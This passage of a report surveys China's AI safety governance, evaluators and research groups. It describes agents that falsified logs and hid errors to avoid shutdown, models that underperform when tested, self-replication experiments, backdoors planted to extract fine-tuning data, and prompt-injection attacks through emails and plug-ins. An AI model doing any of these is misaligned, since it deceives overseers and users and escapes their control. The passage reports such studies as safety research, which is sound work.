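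The appendix on agents takes up nine of the 48 numbered pages in the Chinese part, more than the other two appendices together. According to OhmyNews, it says organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk actions. They should also cancel a retired agent's credentials and clear away any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. These controls work well against an agent that is careless or that an attacker has hijacked but, as with staff, less well against one that is good at hiding what it does.

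### Export controls, illegal content and what "safety" covers

The same framework covers many risks that few Western safety researchers would list. Illegal content comes up repeatedly, for example as a result of bad training data or an attack on a model's safeguards. The framework also includes cognitive warfare, threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity, and "information cocoons" in which users see only what they already like.

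Most surprisingly, TC260 lists disrupted supplies of chips, software and tools as an inherent risk of AI, in the same part of the text as faulty chips and stolen model weights. It complains that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off these supplies. The classification makes more sense as politics than as a technical judgment, because it lets Chinese negotiators present American export controls as a safety problem. The appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews.

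Commentators disagree about how much common ground remains. Hong, a Chinese expert, told China Daily that the second edition brought China closer to international norms such as trustworthy AI. OhmyNews argues that China and the United States define the threat differently, with Americans worried that the technology will escape human control and the Chinese worried that it will escape the order of state and society.

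OhmyNews's contrast oversimplifies, partly because it compares proposals under discussion in the US Congress, such as a ban on developing superintelligence, with a standards committee's list of everything that might go wrong. Such a list will always look broader. OhmyNews acknowledges that the Chinese list includes all the disasters that worry Americans. TC260 and a Western laboratory mean the same thing when they describe a specific behaviour, such as a model underperforming when it detects that it is being tested, and they have probably read the same reports.

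The more general a term is, the less certain it is that people who use it agree. A Chinese official who promises "controllable" AI could mean that a person can switch it off, that it won't produce forbidden content, or that no foreign government can cut off the chips it runs on. The framework supports all three readings. It also doesn't rank its risks, so readers can't tell from the list alone whether TC260 would spend its next budget on addressing sandbagging or cognitive warfare. A participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Beijing had raised these dangers but hadn't decided what it thought about them. The third edition's longer list is consistent with that view.

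Negotiators and researchers can avoid much of this trouble by asking about a particular behaviour and a particular countermeasure. A Chinese and an American expert could give comparable answers to "Do you test whether your models hide their abilities?" but not to "Do you take AI safety seriously?"

### Unsafe agents, from warnings to a mandatory standard

Agents are the best example of how a concern becomes a requirement. TC260 was already working on agents when it wrote the framework's third edition, so the framework did not simply lead to a standard.

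OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Early in 2026, security agencies warned its users about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plugins and software flaws. One of the national vulnerability databases recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in the last two weeks of April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. TC260 responded with a draft guide to using OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal.

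It also published a 90-page report on agents in general, which *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats to them, with countermeasures for each. Most are dangers that companies already face, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report gives less attention to loss of control, although it recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

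TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and wanted six of them within one to two years. A basic security framework came first, and others covered testing, connections between agents and the grading of applications. The third edition of the governance framework later used a similar scheme, with separate entries for an agent's planning, memory and use of tools.

The ministries added political support in May with their joint policy on agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as health care would face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls under the policy, while areas where risks are low would rely on self-regulation.

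The mandatory standard, Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications (智能体应用安全基本要求), became an official project in the summer. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026) calls it the first of its kind in the world and gives its plan number as 20263116-Q-252 (the Q marks a mandatory standard). The CAC is in charge, and China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT lead the drafting. WG9 discussed their progress on 18 July. Around the same time, standard-setters published separate draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

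By early December 2026 no draft of the mandatory standard had been released for public comment, so its requirements are partly guesswork. Yi reports that it will cover agent products and services offered to the public, and that the drafters want requirements that a laboratory can test. He names four dangers: leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that stray from what the user intended. The framework's appendix suggests how the standard is likely to address these, with measures such as unique identities, minimal permissions and human approval for risky actions.

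China Mobile staff have also proposed a way to test agents. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen et al., 2026) describes 55 measures in four groups, with methods that include running the agent and attacking it. The staff submitted it to an international internet standards body as a draft with no official status, so the Chinese standard may look quite different. But a test of this kind would be an advance on the chatbot test, in which assessors only read answers. For example, if a user asks a phone agent to tidy an inbox and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, assessors would have to run the agent to find out whether it obeys the email.

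Like the registration rules, the planned scope leaves a gap, since it would probably exclude agents that a company uses only internally or is still testing. There could also be disputes about what counts as an agent. The May policy, as quoted by Zhao, defines one as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and can book a restaurant table might meet all five conditions or only some, depending on how strictly the drafters read "autonomous".

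The standard must still go through public comment, technical review and approval, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027. The CAC may not wait for it. The agency relied on TC260-003 for chatbots for about 20 months before the national standard replaced that document. If it begins to register agents next year, it could again use a guidance document as the test until the standard is ready.

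## Safety institutes and model evaluators

A safety standard for agents is of little use until someone runs the agents and records what they do. TC260 writes tests but doesn't carry them out, and the CAC relies largely on assessments that companies submit. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to examine frontier models directly, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had a similar body.

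The label covers very different organisations, so it is better to define an AI safety institute by what it does. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies three core functions of the British and American institutes, and treats testing as part of research. Separating the two gives four:

- testing models, to find out what they can do and whether their safeguards hold
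- research into better tests and safeguards
- standards for how developers should measure and manage risk
- representation, which means dealing with other countries' institutes on the nation's behalf

In China different organisations perform these functions, and CnAISDA, which China presents abroad as its safety institute, performs only representation.

### Seven candidates

The table compares the main candidates on the four functions. Its sources are IAPS; Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025); and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). "Little sign" means that public evidence for a function is thin.

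| Body | Testing | Research | Standards | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Through members only | Through members only | Through members only | Its main function |
| CAICT (under MIIT) | Yes, in regular rounds | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (state-backed) | Yes, including frontier risks | Yes | Yes, chairs WG9 | Some |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, BAAI (state-backed) | Yes | Some | Little sign | Yes, through conferences and dialogues |
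| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Beijing-AISI (municipal) | Yes | Yes | Little sign | Mostly through its director |
| Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG (Tsinghua University) | Little sign | On policy | Little sign | Yes |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Little sign | Little sign on safety | Little sign | Co-hosted CnAISDA's launch |

Shanghai AI Laboratory does the widest range of work, but safety isn't its main purpose. IAPS describes it as a government-backed laboratory that primarily aims to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs.

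BAAI has held safety forums at its yearly conference and helps run the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings. It has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). American organisations would find it an awkward partner because the US government has put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named.

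Beijing-AISI is called a safety institute and does much of the work of one for the city of Beijing, but it isn't a member of CnAISDA. Its staff overlap heavily with those of a CnAISDA member, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Beijing-AISI's director, Zeng Yi, is a professor. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Of its 21 authors, 20 list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation and 18 list Zeng's laboratory at the Institute of Automation. CnAISDA therefore has much of Beijing-AISI's expertise through the Institute of Automation, even without Beijing-AISI as a member.

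The last two bodies in the table matter mainly because of the people who lead them. Xue Lan heads I-AIIG. He chaired the science ministry's advisory committee in 2021, when it published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

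### How CnAISDA came together before Paris

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which a Chinese delegation attended. In June 2024, remarks by the American scientist Max Tegmark on a panel at BAAI's conference prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would welcome a Chinese institute. Some people took the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety that July to mean that the leadership might support one.

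Several groups then tried to become that institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A Shanghai group opened in July, and Beijing-AISI, which has a similar name, opened in September. Websites appeared that claimed to belong to the Chinese institute.

The United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. DigiChina recounts the explanations that circulated at the time: the Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

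CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, which I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted. It had eight members:

- BAAI
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under MIIT
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
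- Tsinghua University

Singer and colleagues think the network form let the government avoid choosing one organisation over the others. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations. CnAISDA differed from the French and Indian institutes in its subject, since neither France nor India mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control when announcing theirs.

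Unlike the group's other members, CCID has little record in AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and also works for the defence industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide support services, or argue for development in a group otherwise dominated by people worried about safety.

CnAISDA's name shows the same balancing. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order and calls the body a "research network".

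In Paris, CnAISDA presented a document that called for scientific agreement on red lines, early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and the ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The last demand is hard to reconcile with China's support for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. In an article about the launch, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the network's public champion, conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

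### CnAISDA's backing and its record since

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" but didn't say which part of government. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues mentioned the NDRC as a possible backer, and contacts later told Sheehan that the network was under that agency. The accounts agree, but no public document confirms the link.

CnAISDA has no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, and lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number. UK AISI started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees by mid-2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025 and could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from under 5 percent in late 2023. CnAISDA's members make similar measurements, but under their own names.

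The network has been most visible at conferences. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. At the same conference, CnAISDA lent its name to a slightly expanded version of the company pledges that CAICT had organised earlier. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round.

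Singer and colleagues doubt that CnAISDA has much power beyond that of its members. They expect its influence to come from the standing that a successful launch gave its member institutions and their experts. The steering committee list in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) fits that view. It includes Yao, Xue and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, but it gives Yao's affiliation as the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's as Tsinghua, rather than CnAISDA.

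The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, could displace CnAISDA as China's main forum for discussing AI with foreigners, though this is speculation. Even if the new organisation attracts the ministers, foreign safety researchers would still need technical counterparts, but many already know Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI and could approach them directly.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

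CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024. CAICT also runs a testing platform called Fangsheng, which covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". IAPS found that the platform apparently also checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own.

CAICT's most detailed results, first reported in July 2025, cover 15 open-source coding models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter, counts nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT tested whether the models would write harmful code from a description, alter existing code for a malicious purpose, or go wrong when explaining code. It rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

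The models did worst at refusing to write new code. CAICT published the full results that November, and AI Safety in China's summary reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT judged that 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models turned down fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. They resisted malicious rewriting 53.7 percent of the time.

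These are poor results, but it is hard to infer the level of danger from a failure rate. Some working attack code is trivial, and the rate doesn't measure whether users could have found similar code with a search engine.

CAICT anonymised most of its findings, so readers often can't connect a score with a product. One exception is DeepSeek-R1. CAICT and the finance company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful content rose by 200 percent when testers tried to induce it.

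Ding at first thought the scope of this work was shrinking. The 2024 benchmark had included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update in May 2025 covered only hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* repeats his view and reports that all 15 models tested for this hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. A few issues later, Ding wrote that he had been wrong about the scope because he had missed the coding tests.

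For 2026 CAICT invited companies to register models and products for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The round had five categories:

- the safety of models themselves, including coding models
- the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- applications, such as AI on smartphones
- the use of AI for security work, including automation by agents
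- infrastructure, including an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code

Public results from this round are hard to find. Companies choose whether to take part, and those that do get a certificate to show customers, so the design favours companies that expect to do well. CAICT recruits them with help from the AIIA, the industry alliance it leads. It isn't clear whether the companies pay a fee. Anonymous results probably make companies more willing to take part, but also remove most of the public pressure on a company whose model fails.

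### Where CAICT ranks loss of control

On 24 November 2025 CAICT also published a long report on AI safety, in which it accepted loss of control as a real risk but gave it fairly low priority. The report ranks risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology behind it. The table is based on the summary in AI Safety in China.

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning | Example |
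|---|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely, and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Likely and based on mature technology, but less severe | Chatbots leaking data in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Limited in scope, or not yet a threat to the physical world | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

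CAICT ranks loss of control "medium to low" but still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. The ranking depends heavily on how the risk is described. CAICT tied it to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities, and to machines becoming self-aware, but an agent can break out of a test environment without either. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, both likelihood and maturity ought to score higher on CAICT's own scale. An analyst who quotes the ranking should give its date.

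CAICT's choice of frontier risks is also unusual. It lists "alignment resistance", in which a model resists efforts to align it with human intentions, and emerging self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness is a conversation between AI agents in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because agents may use a compact code simply for speed.

The report leaves out the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly called them important. He is probably the same Yu Xiaohui who became a deputy head of MIIT in September 2026. If so, the ministry now has a senior official who takes these risks seriously.

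CAICT observes that foreign benchmarks put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's coding tests are a partial exception because they measure how much models help with cyber attacks.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025, during that year's World AI Conference. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, sorts dangers into misuse, loss of control, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks from widespread use. The tests cover seven subjects:

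- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical knowledge
- persuasion and manipulation
- scheming, including dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance
- AI research and development that escapes its intended limits
- self-replication
- fraud by groups of agents

The framework defines two thresholds for each subject. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning of danger, and the developer should strengthen the model's safeguards and limit its deployment. Crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable, and the developer should suspend development or deployment. A model below both lines is in the green zone, and the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it.

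In the first risk analysis, which accompanied the framework, the laboratory placed every recent frontier model it tested in the green or yellow zone. It has since tested newer models in an update, version 1.5, which used 17 more complex scenarios from the laboratory's PACEbench benchmark to test cyber offence. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones.

The most interesting result in the update is that when as little as 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data was contaminated, the model became dishonest in unrelated fields too. A company that adapts a model with slightly contaminated data could therefore make it less honest without noticing, especially if the company tests it only in the field it is being adapted for. The update also covers agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools, and agents in real online communities.

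In the original PACEbench study, seven frontier models completed some cyber tasks involving a single vulnerability, did much worse on tasks spanning several machines, and never got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The study concluded in late 2025 that such models didn't yet pose a significant threat in real attacks, but the incidents of 2026 mean that conclusion is no longer reliable.

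The framework suits frontier risk much better than the chatbot registration test does, because it measures dangerous abilities and specifies what should follow from a bad result. But the laboratory cannot impose those consequences. The state also supports the laboratory, which has a mission to help the industry it evaluates, so finding that a leading Chinese model had crossed a red line would test its independence.

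### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI writes about Chinese policy, convenes experts and joins standards work, including WG9. In late 2025 it also began testing models, through a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first edition tracked models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

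The platform uses existing benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score. Its Risk Index is meant to reflect both, since a capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. Concordia AI also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, B scores 70 and 60, and C scores 60 and 30, then B is excluded because A is more capable and less safe. A stays because of its high capability, and C because of its low safety score. Most of the models Concordia AI identified this way were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

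In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The table gives some of the underlying results.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyber attacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
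| CyBench | Hacking competitions | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in biological protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused over 80% of them; 35% refused under 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways round the safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

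Risk varied widely by developer. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed at low risk in all four areas, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in the three areas of misuse. Risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan on biology and for xAI's Grok on loss of control. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but their safety scores were notably lower on biology. These scores are for models as released, before any attempt to remove their safeguards.

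The loss-of-control figures need the most caution. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model that lies in a questionnaire may be unable to evade control, and an honest agent can still do damage when it misunderstands its instructions.

In its first-quarter report, published on 29 May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because new versions of a platform often use harder tests or a different formula. It shouldn't be compared with the 2025 percentages unless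 the older models were rescored in the same way.

Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, but that label doesn't identify its donors or clients. It has also worked with organisations close to what it monitors. It wrote the 2025 framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its staff and those of the developer Z.AI both contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). These partnerships give it access that a distant critic wouldn't have, but they are also a reason to have someone else check its scores. Its scores are easier to check than CAICT's because Concordia's platform names models and uses benchmarks that others can run.

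### A hard case: testing a Chinese model before its release

Suppose the British institute suspects that a forthcoming Chinese open-weight model will be very good at breaking into networks, and wants to test it jointly before the weights are released. CnAISDA is the official contact but has nobody to run the test. It could pass the request to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has suitable methods, or to CAICT, which knows the companies.

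Neither is known to have the power to make the developer give access, so the CAC or MIIT would probably have to arrange it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that Chinese frontier regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming, according to ChinAI. She says it relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government in time. Chinese officials might also not want foreigners to study a model that could find flaws in Chinese networks, and the British might worry about revealing how they test.

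If the request fails, the institute can wait for the release and download the weights. This makes Chinese open-weight models easier for outsiders to examine than closed American ones. But attackers can download the model on the same day, and a bad test result would come too late to stop the release.

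## Research groups working on AI safety and where they publish

Chinese researchers publish dozens of papers a month on the safety of large AI models, mostly in English and mostly from universities. The exact number depends on which research is counted, because four bodies of research share the label *anquan*.

### Four kinds of research under one word

Content moderation researchers try to stop models from producing illegal or unwanted text and images. Security researchers defend AI systems against data poisoning, theft and attempts to trick them into following hostile instructions. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals people intend. Frontier risk researchers build tests to find out whether the most capable models could cause severe harm.

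The table gives one paper for each group. The first comes from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises the other three.

| Kind | Paper | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | FLAMES | Tested whether models give harmless answers and respect Chinese values such as harmony |
| Security | SkillJect | Hid malicious code in plug-ins for coding agents; the attack worked 95% of the time across four models, against 11% for plainly inserted instructions |
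| Alignment | *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* | Gave agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious |
| Frontier risk | AutoControl Arena | Built simulated computer systems automatically, to test agents for dangerous behaviour |

Four papers are labelled *anquan*, a term that covers both safety and security. Two study how models themselves misbehave, rather than forbidden content or outside attackers, and one tests for severe harm.

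Concordia AI has featured all four as technical safety research. This is easy to miss because it calls the papers it counts "frontier AI safety papers". "Frontier" describes the models that researchers study, not the severity of the danger. The 2024 list covered watermarks, deepfake detection and biological misuse, but left out data security, autonomous weapons, the physical security of laboratories and the protection of model weights from theft.

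CAICT now separates content risks from frontier risks too. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added a "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The year's first results, for agents that run on users' own devices, suggest that a separate category is useful, because the agents seldom produced harmful content but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's test plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

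Some research spans both content moderation and AI safety. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive facts, which a Chinese engineer would call content moderation. In January 2026, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used two of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, to study deception. A model that knows a censored fact and denies it behaves much like one that hides information from its users, though a Chinese regulator would see the denial as compliance. Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that the team considered Chinese models ideal for this because researchers otherwise have to build models that lie deliberately.

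### How fast the field has grown

Concordia AI's reports are the main source on the size of the field. The table's first two rows come from the spring 2024 edition. The last two come from the July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
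| The following six months | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 at universities |

The monthly output of Chinese AI safety papers almost quadrupled between spring 2024 and spring 2026. The real growth may be a little slower, since the early figures are averages and the later ones are for single months, which a conference deadline can inflate. Concordia AI's database held over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. AI research as a whole also grew over this period, so the figures don't show that Chinese researchers now devote a larger share of their effort to safety.

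The number of groups is harder to interpret. It fell from 13 to 11 in 2024, even though output had more than doubled, because Concordia AI had raised its standard for including groups. It began requiring each group to have at least one researcher who had been an "anchor author" on three or more papers. Anchor authors are the last two or three authors listed on a paper, usually the senior people guiding the work. Concordia AI dropped five groups, merged two and added four. If it kept the same threshold in 2026, rising output alone would have brought more groups onto the list.

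Concordia AI collects only papers and preprints that study large models or AI for science and have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. This leaves out much of the research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), which researchers often do on small models. The collection also leaves out tests that companies run but never publish.

Some groups are also hard to classify as Chinese or foreign. The 2024 list included a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company.

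Counting papers gives a minor variation on a known attack the same weight as a discovery. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to account for quality by checking who led the groups. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a top conference, or ranked in the top 2 percent of their field by citations. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and slow to change. They also reflect a researcher's whole career, much of which may be unrelated to safety.

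Concordia AI's newsletters give a rough idea of how research subjects have changed. In early 2025 they featured papers on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI that is more capable than people. Later that year, *AI Safety in China #23* covered safer protein models and agents that copy themselves, and the next issue covered more realistic tests of cyber offence. By spring 2026, agents were the main subject.

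This may be partly because Chinese AI research in general concentrates more on popular topics than American research does, as Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports. If safety researchers do the same, less popular subjects could still get little attention even as total output rises. Interpretability was the obvious gap in 2024, but it has since attracted some work, including a March 2026 paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory on the origins of moral indifference in language models.

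### Eight groups to follow

| Group | Led by | Main safety interests |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University, PAIR lab | Yang Yaodong | Alignment, including its social side |
| Tsinghua University, CoAI group | Huang Minlie | Attacks on language models and agents, and defences |
| Fudan University, computer security group | Yang Min | Self-replication and automated tests of agents |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, several groups | Liu Pengfei and others | Alignment; security of agents |
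| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Ways round safeguards; long-term risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | Monitoring of agents; frontier risk tests |
| Alibaba, Qwen team | Company team | Reliable rewards for coding agents |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Reward hacking during training |

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest single contributor, co-authoring roughly one paper in ten. Its best-known safety work is a framework of yellow and red lines, and it also builds monitoring tools and studies how models behave.

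### How firmly safety training holds

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University studied how easily a language model loses its alignment training. In this stage, developers take a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and use far less data to teach it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues saved copies of three Llama models at several points during alignment training. They found it consistently easier to train later copies to behave like earlier ones than the reverse.

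The team also found that models with more training in a desired behaviour lost it faster at first when the training was reversed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for language research.

The researchers found a kind of statistical inertia, in which the huge first stage of training outweighs the small second one. They did not show that a model wants to keep its old behaviour, though the word "resist" and CAICT's term "alignment resistance" might suggest it. The Llama models in the experiment had at most 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to today's frontier models assumes that the trend with model size continues.

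The finding matters most for open-weight models, which outsiders can train further. *Safety at One Shot*, a January 2026 paper by Zhejiang University and others, proposes using a single example to repair a model's safety after further training. This would help a company that had weakened a model by accident, but it wouldn't stop someone who had removed the safeguards on purpose.

Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua studied a risk that developers of open-weight models could pose to their users. Companies often fine-tune these models on private data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that the original developer could plant a backdoor beforehand and later extract that data by querying the fine-tuned model. They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered 76.3 percent of 5,000 private training questions word for word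 in a realistic setting, and 94.9 percent in more favourable conditions.

The experiment, from a Chinese university, shows that the attack is possible but not that anyone has used it. It is still relevant to foreign companies worried about Chinese models.

### The dispute over self-replication

Fudan's work on self-replication is probably the most disputed Chinese safety research. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai, Yang Min and colleagues gave two open-weight models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama model produced a separate, running copy in 50 percent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in 90 percent. In the team's March 2025 follow-up, 11 of the 32 AI systems tested succeeded, including some that used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal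 computer.

The task in the experiment was easier than the paper's title suggests. The researchers asked the model to copy itself, it already had access to its weights, and nobody was defending the machine. To spread across the internet, a model would also have to obtain computing power, get its weights out of a company's systems and keep its copies running.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025). It concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the steps and were improving quickly. This is compatible with Fudan's result, because Fudan tested the copying step while the institute tested the whole chain. Both results predate the summer of 2026, when agents broke into outside systems, so the institute's conclusion is out of date.

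Shanghai AI Laboratory addressed one objection to self-replication tests, that the agents are told to copy themselves, by leaving out that instruction. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), its researchers gave agents ordinary jobs, such as sharing out work among servers, and checked whether they created more copies than the job needed. More than half of the 21 models tested scored above a risk threshold that the researchers chose themselves. An agent that starts too many copies under pressure may simply be managing servers badly.

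### Agents that put the task first

Much of the research from 2026 concerns agents that break rules to finish a task. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested 10 frontier models on dilemmas of this kind. Eight misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases.

Two situations triggered the misbehaviour. An agent that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, and an agent that served one person or group bent the rules in their favour. Better reasoning changed the misbehaviour from strategic deception to open rule-breaking with a justification, but didn't reduce it.

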